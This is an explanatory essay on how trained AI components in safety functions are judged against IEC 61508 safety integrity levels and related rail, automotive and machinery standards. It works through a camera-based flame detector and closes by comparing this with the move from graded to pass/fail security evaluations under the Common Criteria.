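# Graded or pass/fail: how AI components are assessed against safety integrity levels

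## What is a safety integrity level, and what is judged against it?

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable a safety function must be, on a four-level scale from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises, for example by closing a fuel valve or stopping a press before it reaches a hand. The scale comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, last revised in 2010. Process plants, railways and machine builders use it or standards derived from it.

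Engineers wrote the standard for sensors, circuits and conventional programs. Some now want to use trained AI models in safety functions, and assessors have to decide what kind of verdict to give such a model. They could find it fit or unfit for a given level, place it on a scale, cap the claim that can be made for it, or allow it only under certain conditions. Which of these makes sense depends on what a SIL measures and what it is a property of, and people often use the term loosely on both points.

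### From a hazard to a number

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the Bureau of Indian Standards' reissue of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI in safety functions. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers reduce a risk until it is tolerable, meaning a level that people accept in a given context and with the current state of the art. They first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, the step that includes safety functions, and only then rely on information for the user.

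For example, a flame detector might use a camera aimed at a fuel pump and its pipework, and a trained image model that detects whether the picture shows a fire. If it does, a controller closes the valve that feeds the pump. The plant needs this detector less than once a year. A missed fire is a dangerous failure, while a false alarm from a welder's torch or a low sun causes only a needless shutdown.

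Suppose a fire would break out at the pump once every 20 years, only the safety function could stop it from spreading, and the owner can tolerate a fire spreading once every 4,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one fire in 200. This is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, so the requirement is SIL 2.

IEC 61508 has two sets of bands, one for functions needed no more than once a year and one for functions in frequent or continuous use. *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand's course material at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives both sets with typical uses.

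| Level | Rare use: average PFD | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Railway signalling |

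There are two measures because the two types of function cause harm in different ways. A failed flame detector causes harm only if there is a fire, so its measure is the probability that it won't work when one starts. A function that controls a machine continuously creates a hazard as soon as it fails, so its measure is how often it fails. The two columns match at about one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in 100 demands fails once a century. A function with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour also fails once a century, if a year is rounded to 10,000 hours.

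IEC does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety system, because it regards these figures as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. At the low end of the scale, the standard does not apply if a single system is enough to make the risk tolerable and needs less than SIL 1.

### Failures one can count and failures one cannot

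Engineers can measure or calculate a figure such as 0.005 for hardware failures, which are only part of the problem. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explained to the 61508 Association, an industry group, that hardware wears out and breaks at random moments but at fairly steady rates. His sample data sheet for a position sensor lists 2.1 dangerous failures per million hours that the sensor's own diagnostics would not catch. If the owner tests the sensor once a year, such a fault goes undetected for half a year on average. The chance that the sensor has failed in this way at any given moment is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,380 hours, or 0.0092. The sheet gives a PFD of 0.0094.

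This arithmetic does not work for systematic failures. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. The cause may be a wrong specification, or two parts of a program writing to the same variable at the same time. Replacing the unit does not help, because the new one has the same flaw.

For these failures, IEC 61508 uses tables of techniques instead of a calculation. Each table lists techniques by row and SILs by column, and each entry gives how strongly the standard recommends the technique at that SIL and how thoroughly the developer must carry it out. Reeve reproduces the table for the final validation of a system. Documentation is mandatory at every level, but the required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Block diagrams and plain descriptions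 are enough for low effectiveness, while high effectiveness requires uniform guidelines for content, checklists and formal control of changes. Field experience is a recommended technique up to SIL 3, but the standard advises against relying on it at SIL 4.

The link between these tables and the numerical bands is a convention. IEC's draft third edition of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified, but that a developer who has met all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its target figure. So when a conventional program is part of a SIL 2 function, its developers have normally followed the practices that experience and judgement associate with programs of that quality, without anyone having observed that it fails less than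 once in 100 demands.

Lundteigen and Rausand say that a reliability target alone is not enough because the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and hourly failure rates mainly cover hardware. A SIL adds rules meant to keep errors of specification, programming, installation and maintenance negligible. A function must meet the hardware, software and systematic requirements for a level before anyone may claim that level for it.

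### Why AI falls on the systematic side

Software has no parts that wear out, so when programs began to carry out safety functions, the field shifted its attention from random breakdowns to design mistakes. Trained models are treated the same way. If the flame detector misses a fire, the cause lies in its training data, its architecture or the conditions of use.

When training ends before a system enters service, most of the chance in a learned model lies in which examples the developers happened to collect and in how the training ran. Once they freeze the model, it will make the same mistake on the same picture every time, and so will every copy. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries, studies this case, though it calls learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic and classical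 ones essentially deterministic.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes the systematic view furthest. Khlaaf argues that methods built on random part failures do not suit AI, because measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and diverts attention from the design problems that cause the failures. The point about diverted attention is hard to dispute, but "technically infeasible" is a little too strong. The flaw in a frozen model is fixed, but the fires it meets vary, so there is a meaningful probability that it will miss a fire even though nothing in the detector breaks at random. Whether anyone can estimate that probability well enough for a SIL is a separate and harder problem.

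The tables of techniques are also hard to apply to machine learning. They depend on someone writing down what the program must do and then checking the program against it, but nobody can write out in pixels what a fire looks like. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, development with machine learning relies much less on a specification as its starting point, because the data largely define the behaviour.

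Vision models also fail in ways that a code review would not reveal. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists gaps in the training data, a bias towards common cases, wrong labels and accidental correlations. One model for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A flame detector could similarly learn to associate fire with black smoke and then miss a clean-burning gas. The calculation for hardware therefore does not apply to AI, and the prescribed practices only partly fit. IEC's draft third edition covers some AI methods only together with additional requirements in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

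### The function has a SIL, the component does not

A SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a system or any part of one, according to IEC's explanatory text, which the equipment maker Omron reprints in *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*. Suppliers' phrases such as "SIL 2 sensors" and "SIL 3 controllers" are therefore wrong if taken literally. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that they mean the part is capable of supporting safety functions up to that level. This capability is necessary but not sufficient for the function to reach the level.

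Reeve's position sensor shows why. Its data sheet rates it as suitable for SIL 2 as far as design faults go, and its PFD of 0.0094 is within the SIL 2 band. But the safety function also needs a controller and a valve, and its PFD is approximately the sum of all three. The limit for SIL 2 is 0.01, which leaves 0.0006 for the controller and valve together. If the valve alone has a PFD of 0.005, the total is more than 0.014 and the function reaches only SIL 1. Bad installation can also stop a function from working properly, even when the parts are good.

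IEC has included this point in the draft third edition. A note in the scope allows people to apply the standard to parts of a safety function, but adds that "it does not provide a final SIL statement" for such a part. The draft also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component achieves. The final ballot closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC's third edition (2026). IEC has not yet published the text, so the 2010 edition still applies. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

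Systematic capability (SC) is a rating for a component, which the standard calls an "element". It runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses the confidence that the component is free enough of design faults for the SIL with the same number. The rating applies only to a stated task, and only if the user follows the component's safety manual. In Reeve's example, a temperature sensor is rated SC 2 for measuring between 0 and 100°C, to within two degrees, and sending the reading over a standard current loop. The rating no longer applies if someone uses the sensor at 150°C or skips the maintenance.

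A developer can earn the rating in three ways. The usual one is to follow the prescribed lifecycle and techniques from the start. Another is to use operating records to show that the component is proven in use. The third, for software that already exists, is to meet a separate set of requirements in the standard. In each case someone independent of the design examines the evidence, and Reeve notes that some of the judgements are qualitative.

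"A SIL 2 neural network" means that somebody has enough confidence in how the network was developed to allow its use in safety functions up to SIL 2, for one stated task and within the limits of its safety manual. It does not mean that the network misses fewer than one fire in 100, or that the camera, network, controller and valve together make up a SIL 2 function. Sometimes the manufacturer has qualified only the processor that runs the network, and the rating then covers the processor's hardware but not what the network has learned.

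Railways use SILs, but some other industries have their own scales. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Machine builders use performance levels from a to e under ISO 13849, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) refers to a mapping between these and SILs. In aviation, design assurance levels run from A, the most demanding, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E. The levels do not correspond one to one across industries, because each industry derives them from different questions about severity, exposure and control.

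### Arguments and boundaries

The assurance case, or safety case, becomes important when a system includes AI. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the flame detector, the top claim might be that the function stops fires at the pump dependably enough for SIL 2. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the test images resemble the fires that could occur there, and each would need its own support. The draft third edition permits an assurance case as one way to demonstrate conformity, but the case must show that the developer has met every relevant requirement. An argument that the detector is safe enough for some other reason would not demonstrate conformity.

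The other idea is the operating domain, the conditions in which developers design a component to work and show that it does. Khlaaf borrows the concept from automated driving and wants developers to define such a domain for AI systems in general, because otherwise an assessor would have to consider unlimited uses and the risks that come with them. The old data sheets already include something similar. The one for Reeve's position sensor lists a temperature range of −20 to +70°C, a replacement date after ten years and a warning that nobody has assessed the sensor's digital output for safety use.

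For the flame detector, the list would be longer and vaguer, covering distance, lighting, steam, dirt on the lens and the fuels that might burn. A restriction on an AI component is only as good as the means of detecting violations. An operator can use a thermometer to check whether the sensor is too hot, but no simple instrument can show that a scene has become unlike the training data. The National Academies recommend, ideally, a detector for the domain itself, which prevents operation outside it. They add that this detector will also make mistakes if it depends on machine learning.

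### Four things that can have grades

People who call for graded assessment do not always want the same thing graded. It could be the requirement, the dependability achieved, confidence in that dependability, or permission to operate.

Assessors accept that SILs already grade the safety requirement. For example, one plant may need SIL 1 at a pump and another SIL 3 at a wellhead.

Achieved dependability is how well something actually performs, and it varies continuously. A detector that misses one fire in 120 and one that misses one in 900 both fall in the SIL 2 band when considered alone. Lundteigen and Rausand also distinguish a claimed SIL, which engineers predict from design and tests before installation, from an achieved SIL, which is based on operating experience. That experience accumulates very slowly for a function that a plant needs less than once a year.

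Confidence is how sure we can be of the performance. A detector that has caught all of 5,000 test fires justifies more confidence than one that has caught all of 50. A detector that misses one fire in 100 would still catch all 50 about 60% of the time, but would have practically no chance of catching all 5,000.

In practice, a component's systematic capability (SC) number shows which SIL's requirements it has met, although systematic capability is defined as a measure of confidence and so looks like a grade of this kind. A component with most of the evidence for SC 2 does not get SC 1.8. It gets SC 1 if it meets all the requirements for SC 1, and otherwise it gets no SC number. Electropedia's *safety integrity level* (2017), an entry in IEC's online dictionary taken from a railway standard, also defines the SIL itself in terms of confidence, as a "required degree of confidence" with regard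 to systematic failures.

Permission is what the operator may do with the component. A regulator or plant owner might let the flame detector close the valve on its own, only in daylight, or only alongside a conventional detector.

The dispute over AI concerns dependability, confidence and permission, and a pass/fail verdict gives a single answer for all three. An assessor who rejects the detector with 50 test fires does so because they lack confidence in it. But the rejection also denies permission, whether the detector would miss one fire in ten or one in ten thousand.

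## How do current standards decide whether an AI method may be used?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers AI in one row of a table in IEC 61508-3, the part on software. The table lists techniques for software architecture, including "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard marks this technique NR ("not recommended") at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

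A "not recommended" rating creates an obligation to justify using the technique. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures…* explains that anyone who uses such a technique should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The same applies to anyone who leaves out a highly recommended technique. Omron adds that the software tables are not checklists, and that no formula exists for combining techniques into a guaranteed result. A developer who wants a trained model in the SIL 2 flame detector may therefore try to justify it, and the assessor may refuse. The row does not specify how good the reasons must be.

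### Which AI is "not recommended"?

People disagree about which AI the row covers. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post from about 2018, reads it as covering AI in general, at every level above SIL 1. It lists complexity among the main objections, because functional safety engineers prefer designs simple enough to check.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) read the row more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They think the row concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system. Such a system would change its own behaviour after a fault in ways nobody could predict. On their reading, the row does not apply to a model that carries out the safety function's normal task, because that model is not reacting to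 a fault in the control system.

The layout of the table supports them. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which goes through the table row by row, the AI row comes between graceful degradation, in which a system drops to a reduced service after a fault, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which it rearranges itself. IEC's own explanation of the row, which Braband and Schäbe reprint, mentions rules that developers might derive directly from the specification and then check against it. Nobody can do that with a network that has learned from pictures of fires. Ladkin (2024) similarly writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that standard verification methods mostly work for AI built from explicit rules and logic, but not for machine learning.

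The explanation lists fault forecasting, maintenance and supervisory actions as well as repair, but the narrow reading still fits the text better. That reading helps a developer less than one might hope, because even if the row does not apply to the flame detector's model, the rest of the standard does. Ladkin observes that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Braband and Schäbe do not claim otherwise, but they want the assessor to examine the model in depth and would count its errors towards the function's allowance for random failures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the row is under review for future editions of IEC 61508.

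### Railways apply the mark to all machine learning

This dispute does not arise under EN 50716, the European rail standard for software. The full text, *Railway Applications* (2023), comes from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, and is partly intended to support EU rail law. It has a similar table, but the row reads "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with no mention of fault correction. The row is marked NR at all four SILs and has no recommendation either way only for Basic Integrity, the rail category below SIL 1. A camera-based flame detector in a locomotive's engine bay would therefore need a written justification even at SIL 1. For the same detector at a fuel pump, IEC 61508 has no NR mark at SIL 1 on either reading.

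The developer must give the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document the plan refers to. CENELEC also publishes approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the developer applied the techniques correctly. If the developer uses a different combination and can justify it, the assessor "may" accept it but does not have to.

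CENELEC gives its reasons in an annex. It describes four problems and is not confident that either existing techniques or those now under development can solve them:

- The training data must cover enough cases that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service.
- Testers cannot know how much of a trained model their tests have exercised, because they cannot analyse its structure, and for the same reason they cannot fall back on static analysis, the inspection of a program without running it.
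- The great advantage of machine learning is that it generalises to cases nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that the model has learned the right function.
- A small change to a picture can completely change how a model classifies it, partly because the model has learned correlations and not causes.

These objections are about the state of the art. CENELEC writes that developers have to overcome them before machine learning can count as a viable technique, and that no generally recognised good practice has emerged. The annex also distinguishes the learned behaviour from the software around it. Building a model and programming the training algorithm are conventional software engineering, so if the application needs a SIL, developers must write that software to the rules for that SIL.

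CENELEC's draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June. It contains no new technical requirements and mainly adds guidance for rail software developers on AI tools, including generative AI. According to an outline of the working group's aims, also titled *Railway Applications*, the amendment should make clear that the table is for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. An engineer could then use an AI tool to help write or check a program, under the standard's rules for tools, but a trained model inside a train's safety function would still be marked NR.

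### Sorting AI by its use and by its method

A table of techniques gives the same mark to a small fitted formula and a very large neural network, and it ignores what the AI does in the plant. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by both the kind of method and its role. Ladkin points out that it is a technical report, so it contains only guidance, not requirements. Courts and other outsiders still treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

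The report's first axis is the usage level, which depends on how much influence the AI has over a safety function. The fuel pump examples are illustrations.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the fuel pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A model that closes the fuel valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make those decisions | A model that checks another sensor |
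| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool that writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | An early warning that changes how often the function is needed |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that counts deliveries on a separate computer |

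The second axis is the technology class, which depends on how far known methods can show that the AI has the properties required for safety. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods for the rest. In class III, those standards do not work, and no known set of methods would fill the gap.

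ISO and IEC then cross the two axes, in what they call an example of a classification table. In shortened form it looks like this:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus extra requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

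For class II, the report gives a procedure but leaves the choice of properties to each project. Developers start from desirable properties, break them down into topics, choose methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the flame detector, one property might be that the training pictures represent the fires that could occur at the pump. One topic could then be clean-burning gases. Developers would count the pictures for each fuel and type of lighting, and the criterion would be a minimum number for each. They repeat this procedure for data collection, for learning and for the production of outputs. The criteria then support an overall acceptance argument, such as an assurance case, which has to agree with a principle for accepting risk, such as keeping it as low as reasonably practicable.

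The scheme is graded in classes I and II, because the work increases with the class and the extra requirements vary with the usage level. Class III is ruled out at every usage level except D. A class III model that gives an early warning (level C) therefore gets the same entry as one that closes the valve (A1), although a mistake in the warning does far less harm.

The scheme grades how difficult assurance is, not how dependable a model is, and its table does not include SILs. A flame detector for SIL 1 and one for SIL 3 would be in the same cell if they used the same method in the same way. Whatever the cell, the assessor still has to decide at the end whether the developer has met the requirements.

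Much therefore depends on the border between classes II and III, but the report gives little guidance on where it lies. The report assigns techniques to classes only in examples, and it calls deep learning models "more likely" class II or class III. Two competent assessors could classify the same vision model differently. The border also moves, because ISO and IEC limit the class III entry to what people knew at the time of publication. A new verification method could bring a model into class II without any change to the model.

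The notes to the table also restrict learning during operation, allowing it only at level D. AI at levels A1 to C may learn only during development. Elsewhere the text is less strict and calls for very careful consideration before anyone uses systems that learn in service at levels A to C. Ladkin's main example is a modified F-15 fighter on which NASA tested a neural network that helped pilots keep control after damage to the wings or tail. Networks of this kind can adapt in flight. Ladkin argues that the report describes AI as a store of knowledge that answers queries with predictions, which does not fit a controller that sends commands to actuators. The objection matters less for the flame detector, which does answer a query about whether a picture shows a fire.

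### One network can contain several classes

Each "technology element" of an AI product has its own class, rather than the whole product having one. A deployed neural network needs hardware, machine code, software libraries, compilers and a framework, as well as the model. The lower layers resemble any other software. For example, programmers write the C++ libraries that do the arithmetic, and a reviewer can check them systematically under IEC 61508-3, so these libraries are in class I. The learned model is more likely to be in class II or III.

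An annex to the report goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 and gives many examples of this split. Rules about suitable programming languages work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, is possible for some parts but hardly for the whole system. Black-box testing works for AI as it does for any other component. The tools are similarly split, since developers typically train a model with general-purpose software such as TensorFlow, which has no safety certificate, and may then use a certified tool to convert it into the form that runs in service.

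ISO and IEC allow a model with learned parameters to be class I, rather than II or III, if engineers can analyse the parameters after training and confirm them with their own knowledge. For example, a simple flame detector might compare the brightness in two infrared bands and raise an alarm above a certain ratio. Even if a program found that ratio by fitting data, an engineer can check it against the physics of flames. Nobody can do the same for the millions of weights in an image model. The class therefore depends much less on the label "AI" than on whether people can understand and verify what the machine has learned.

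The safety assessment includes all the elements, even those that existing methods already cover. A supplier cannot get a class III model accepted by showing that the libraries it runs on are class I.

### The flame detector in three uses

If the camera's model decides whether to close the fuel valve, its usage level is A1. A large image network is not in class I, but if the developer can find a convincing set of extra methods, it is in class II and the work can go ahead. Otherwise, the table does not allow the model to be used at this level, however well it scores in tests.

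The model could instead check another sensor, looking for dirt on the window of a conventional infrared detector that controls the valve. This is level A2, because the AI is part of the safety system but makes no shutdown decision. ISO and IEC warn that the evaluation can change with the role of the diagnosis. For example, suppose the infrared detector has the same rate of undetected dangerous failures as Reeve's position sensor and the same yearly test, so its PFD is also about 0.0092. The limit for the whole function is 0.005, so the detector alone exceeds it. If the owner claims that the camera reveals half of these failures at once and that staff repair them promptly, the detector's PFD falls to about 0.0046. This is just under the limit, before counting the controller and the valve, and only because of the AI. If the owner does not rely on that reduction and the camera is one check among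 many, its mistakes matter much less.

In the third use, the model only sends a warning to a control room, and the infrared detector closes the valve on its own. This is usually level C. An operator who sees the warning might close a leaking joint before the gas ignites, so the safety function would have fewer fires to deal with. An operator who trusts the camera might also assume that all is well when no warning comes. ISO and IEC give a change in the demand on a safety system as their example of level C, and they caution that human oversight can introduce its own risks. To reach level D, the owner would have to show enough separation and control of behaviour that the model has no impact on the safety function.

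A component described as "advising only" can also have a more serious use. IEC notes in the draft third edition that a person can form part of a safety-related system. If the plant has no infrared detector and relies on the operator to stop the fuel after a warning, the warning is part of the safety function. The camera's usage level is then A1 or A2, depending on how much the operator can see and decide independently, and the owner cannot claim level C.

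### The classes enter the scope of IEC 61508

The technology classes would help decide what the third edition of IEC 61508 covers. The draft scope clause includes class I software algorithms, but it includes class II algorithms only in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause does not mention class III algorithms, though IEC states in a note that the SIL concept can apply to hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A chip maker could therefore support a SIL 3 claim for a processor even if the class III model running on it had no route to conformity.

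This turns an advisory classification scheme into a condition of entry. IEC has also added definitions of the classes to the draft part on terminology. The usage levels do not appear in the scope clause. Once admitted, a class I method gets no special treatment. IEC keeps the annex on choosing software techniques binding in the draft, so developers would still have to work through its tables.

None of this is in force yet. In its summary of changes, IEC describes the text on AI as a clarification of the scope and refers to external guidance, so the important decisions for class II will be in TS 22440.

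A joint working group is writing that specification. BSI, the British standards body, describes the group as a collaboration between the AI committee of ISO and IEC and the IEC subcommittee for functional safety. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 3 the examples. The Serbian standards institute lists Part 3 as a committee draft, an early stage, with a comment period that closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, the standard will refer developers of class II systems to requirements they cannot yet use.

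The published scopes do not specify how the requirements will vary with the SIL. DIN, the German standards institute, states that Part 1 is for use together with the applicable functional safety standards, which suggests that the SIL will come from those standards and that TS 22440 will add to them. The scopes would allow TS 22440 to require the same evidence at SIL 1 and SIL 3, require more at SIL 3, or limit the SIL for class II. This is the most important open point for the flame detector, because its owner needs to know what evidence a class II model needs for SIL 2.

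### Road vehicles use an argument in place of a table

In the car industry, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in safety-related functions on board vehicles and is not restricted to particular AI methods. Manufacturers build an assurance argument for each project instead of following detailed requirements, which ISO considers impossible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals to develop the specification in several parts, starting with concepts and general requirements.

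ISO separates two sources of danger. One is a malfunction, such as a fault in the chip that runs the model, for which the specification adapts ISO 26262. The other is a functional insufficiency, in which everything works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as when a model misses a stop sign because a branch covers part of it. For this, the specification extends ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

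Car manufacturers assign ASILs, the industry's counterpart to SILs, in the hazard analysis under ISO 26262, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The vehicle-level analysis produces safety requirements. Some of these are allocated to the AI system, and its developers then argue that the system meets them.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. An analysis of the vehicle first sets how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. Engineers then derive requirements for the model from that limit, the number of signs the vehicle will meet, the number of camera frames that will show each one, and the distance the vehicle needs to stop. The model must correctly detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true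 position. Where there is no sign, it must report none with a probability above 99% per frame.

These percentages describe single frames and would look very poor next to a SIL. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would mean a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. The vehicle's decision-making system therefore has to combine several frames and other information before it brakes. The model's requirement only makes sense as a share of the requirement for the whole vehicle.

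Developers must also tell the vehicle's designers if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for some of the inputs it may receive. This is more useful than a bare failure because the designers learn where the model is weak and can protect the vehicle there. In Hawkins's example, an earlier stage might reject pictures that are too dark, which could put the vehicle into a safe state. A similar report on the flame detector might show that it meets its target in clear air but not in steam.

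The ISO specification compares its approach with the classes of TR 5469 but does not adopt them. It likens cases where ISO 26262 is sufficient for an AI technology to class I. It has no counterpart to class III, so it rules out no method in advance. Evaluators of the argument must make the difficult decision of whether the evidence is strong enough for the requirements passed down from the vehicle level. Their judgment is more flexible than a table but harder to reproduce, since two evaluators are more likely to disagree about an argument than about an NR mark. Acceptance is not permanent, because the specification provides for periodic re-evaluation of the argument while vehicles are in use and for renewed validation and approval after developers retrain a model.

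## What speaks for a pass/fail verdict, and where does AI strain it?

Whichever standard applies, someone has to decide whether a component is good enough. There are good reasons to make that decision a plain yes or no, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. A yes or no can still look crude for something as variable as a trained model.

### A shortfall is a risk nobody accepted

The fuel pump's owner can tolerate a spreading fire once every 4,000 years, which sets the limit of one missed fire in 200. If the finished safety function missed one fire in 50, a fire would spread once every 1,000 years on average, four times as often as the owner can tolerate. It would be a decent SIL 1 function, but the pump needs SIL 2, and the people who work near it would bear a risk that nobody has agreed to.

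The owner can provide the missing risk reduction another way, for example with a second protective device. The first function then needs only a lower safety integrity level, and the assessor still decides yes or no on whether it meets that level.

One objection to a pass/fail verdict is that the threshold is less exact than it looks. The figure of one fire every 20 years is an estimate, and if fires actually break out once every ten years, the function has to be twice as good. A PFD of 0.0049 passes and 0.0051 fails, although no test at the plant could tell them apart. Any threshold has this problem, so it is a weak reason for having none. Still, a narrow pass deserves less trust than the verdict suggests, and a careful designer leaves a margin.

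A pass/fail verdict also needs a rule for when evidence is missing. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British engineering institution IET, the UK's enforcing authorities expect developers to demonstrate, where necessary, that a system is safe. The IET recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. On this view, a model without convincing evidence fails, even if it would perform very well in practice. Anyone who wants to give it a middling grade has to explain why the people near the equipment should bear the uncertainty rather than the supplier.

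### A claim that other people can build on

The engineer who assembles the shutdown function buys the camera, the controller and the valve from different companies. She needs each supplier to give her a claim she can combine with the others, and the conditions under which it holds. A pass for SIL 2 at a stated task gives her both. She can't put "moderately well assured" into a calculation or compare it with a requirement, so she would have to redo the assessment. That would require the training data and probably the model, which the supplier may not want to hand over.

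Clear verdicts also make it easier to say who is responsible. If the camera has passed for clear air at up to 20 metres, the supplier is responsible for its performance within those limits, and the owner is responsible for mounting it at 30 metres. If the owner had instead accepted a component graded "fairly good", an investigator would struggle to say after a fire whether the supplier had delivered less than it promised or the owner had accepted too much risk.

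A pass/fail rule also leaves less room for bargaining under commercial pressure. Rejecting a component costs its supplier money and delays a plant, so everyone involved has a reason to argue that a grade just below the threshold is good enough. There is some evidence of this pressure from information security, where the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how security evaluations go wrong, finds prescribed tests much less exposed to it than vulnerability analysis, whose depth is partly up to the evaluator. Patel worked in one laboratory from 2019 to 2021 and makes no claim about how common the problem is.

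### The US gives up graded security levels

Information security has also tried something close to both approaches. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes down what the product is supposed to do, an accredited laboratory checks it, and a national body issues a certificate that some thirty countries recognise. The certificate traditionally came with an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level meant that the evaluators had examined more design documents and tested the product more deeply, not that it had more security features.

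The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), abandoned these levels in the early 2010s. Its director at the time, Janine Pedersen, explained why in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. Officials had found the levels too subjective, since two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach vastly different results, depending on what they chose to measure. The language of the approvals was hard to apply. The levels were also a generic scale for every kind of technology, and evaluation had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product". Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* had reported in 2010 that critics objected to the lower levels because they involved virtually no functional testing.

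NIAP replaced the levels with protection profiles. A profile lists the security requirements for one type of product, and evaluators run prescribed tests for each requirement. Under the rule of exact conformance, the vendor must claim what the profile requires, no more and no less, and the product either passes or fails. Vendors can sell commercial security products for use in US national security systems only if the products comply with NIAP's requirements.

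*Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), NIAP's brochure for buyers and vendors, promises that agencies can buy without further testing of their own, that acquisition decisions will become clearer, and that vendors will get a faster and more predictable process. These benefits largely match the arguments above. *As You Like It!*, written around 2017 by the testing laboratory atsec, makes the point about integrators more precisely. It says that open claims with only an EAL attached require a buyer who is an expert in the Common Criteria, whereas a buyer can rely on exact conformance without much expertise.

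Almost two years after the change, Pedersen still saw agencies asking for a particular EAL in their tenders, and she warned them that they would get an old product or none.

Other countries only partly followed. In CCRA (2012), the countries that recognise each other's certificates all said they expected shared profiles to help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective" results. By atsec's count, over 70% of evaluations claimed some profile by about 2017, but only around 30% used exact conformance. The exact conformance rule appeared in the standard in 2005, disappeared a year later, and officially returned with CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021). According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), European profiles still let customers choose an assurance level.

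### What the change bought and what it cost

According to Patel, exact conformance makes products within a category comparable but doesn't grade how deeply they were evaluated, whereas assurance levels grade depth but make products harder to compare. He calls the result of exact conformance a certificate of "one bit". The laboratory learns which requirements it tested thoroughly and which only lightly, but the certificate doesn't record this. For example, evaluators can easily test how a network device answers incoming connections, because they control the machine that connects to it. Making the device start a connection with the settings a test needs is much harder, so coverage is thinner there, but both requirements get the same pass.

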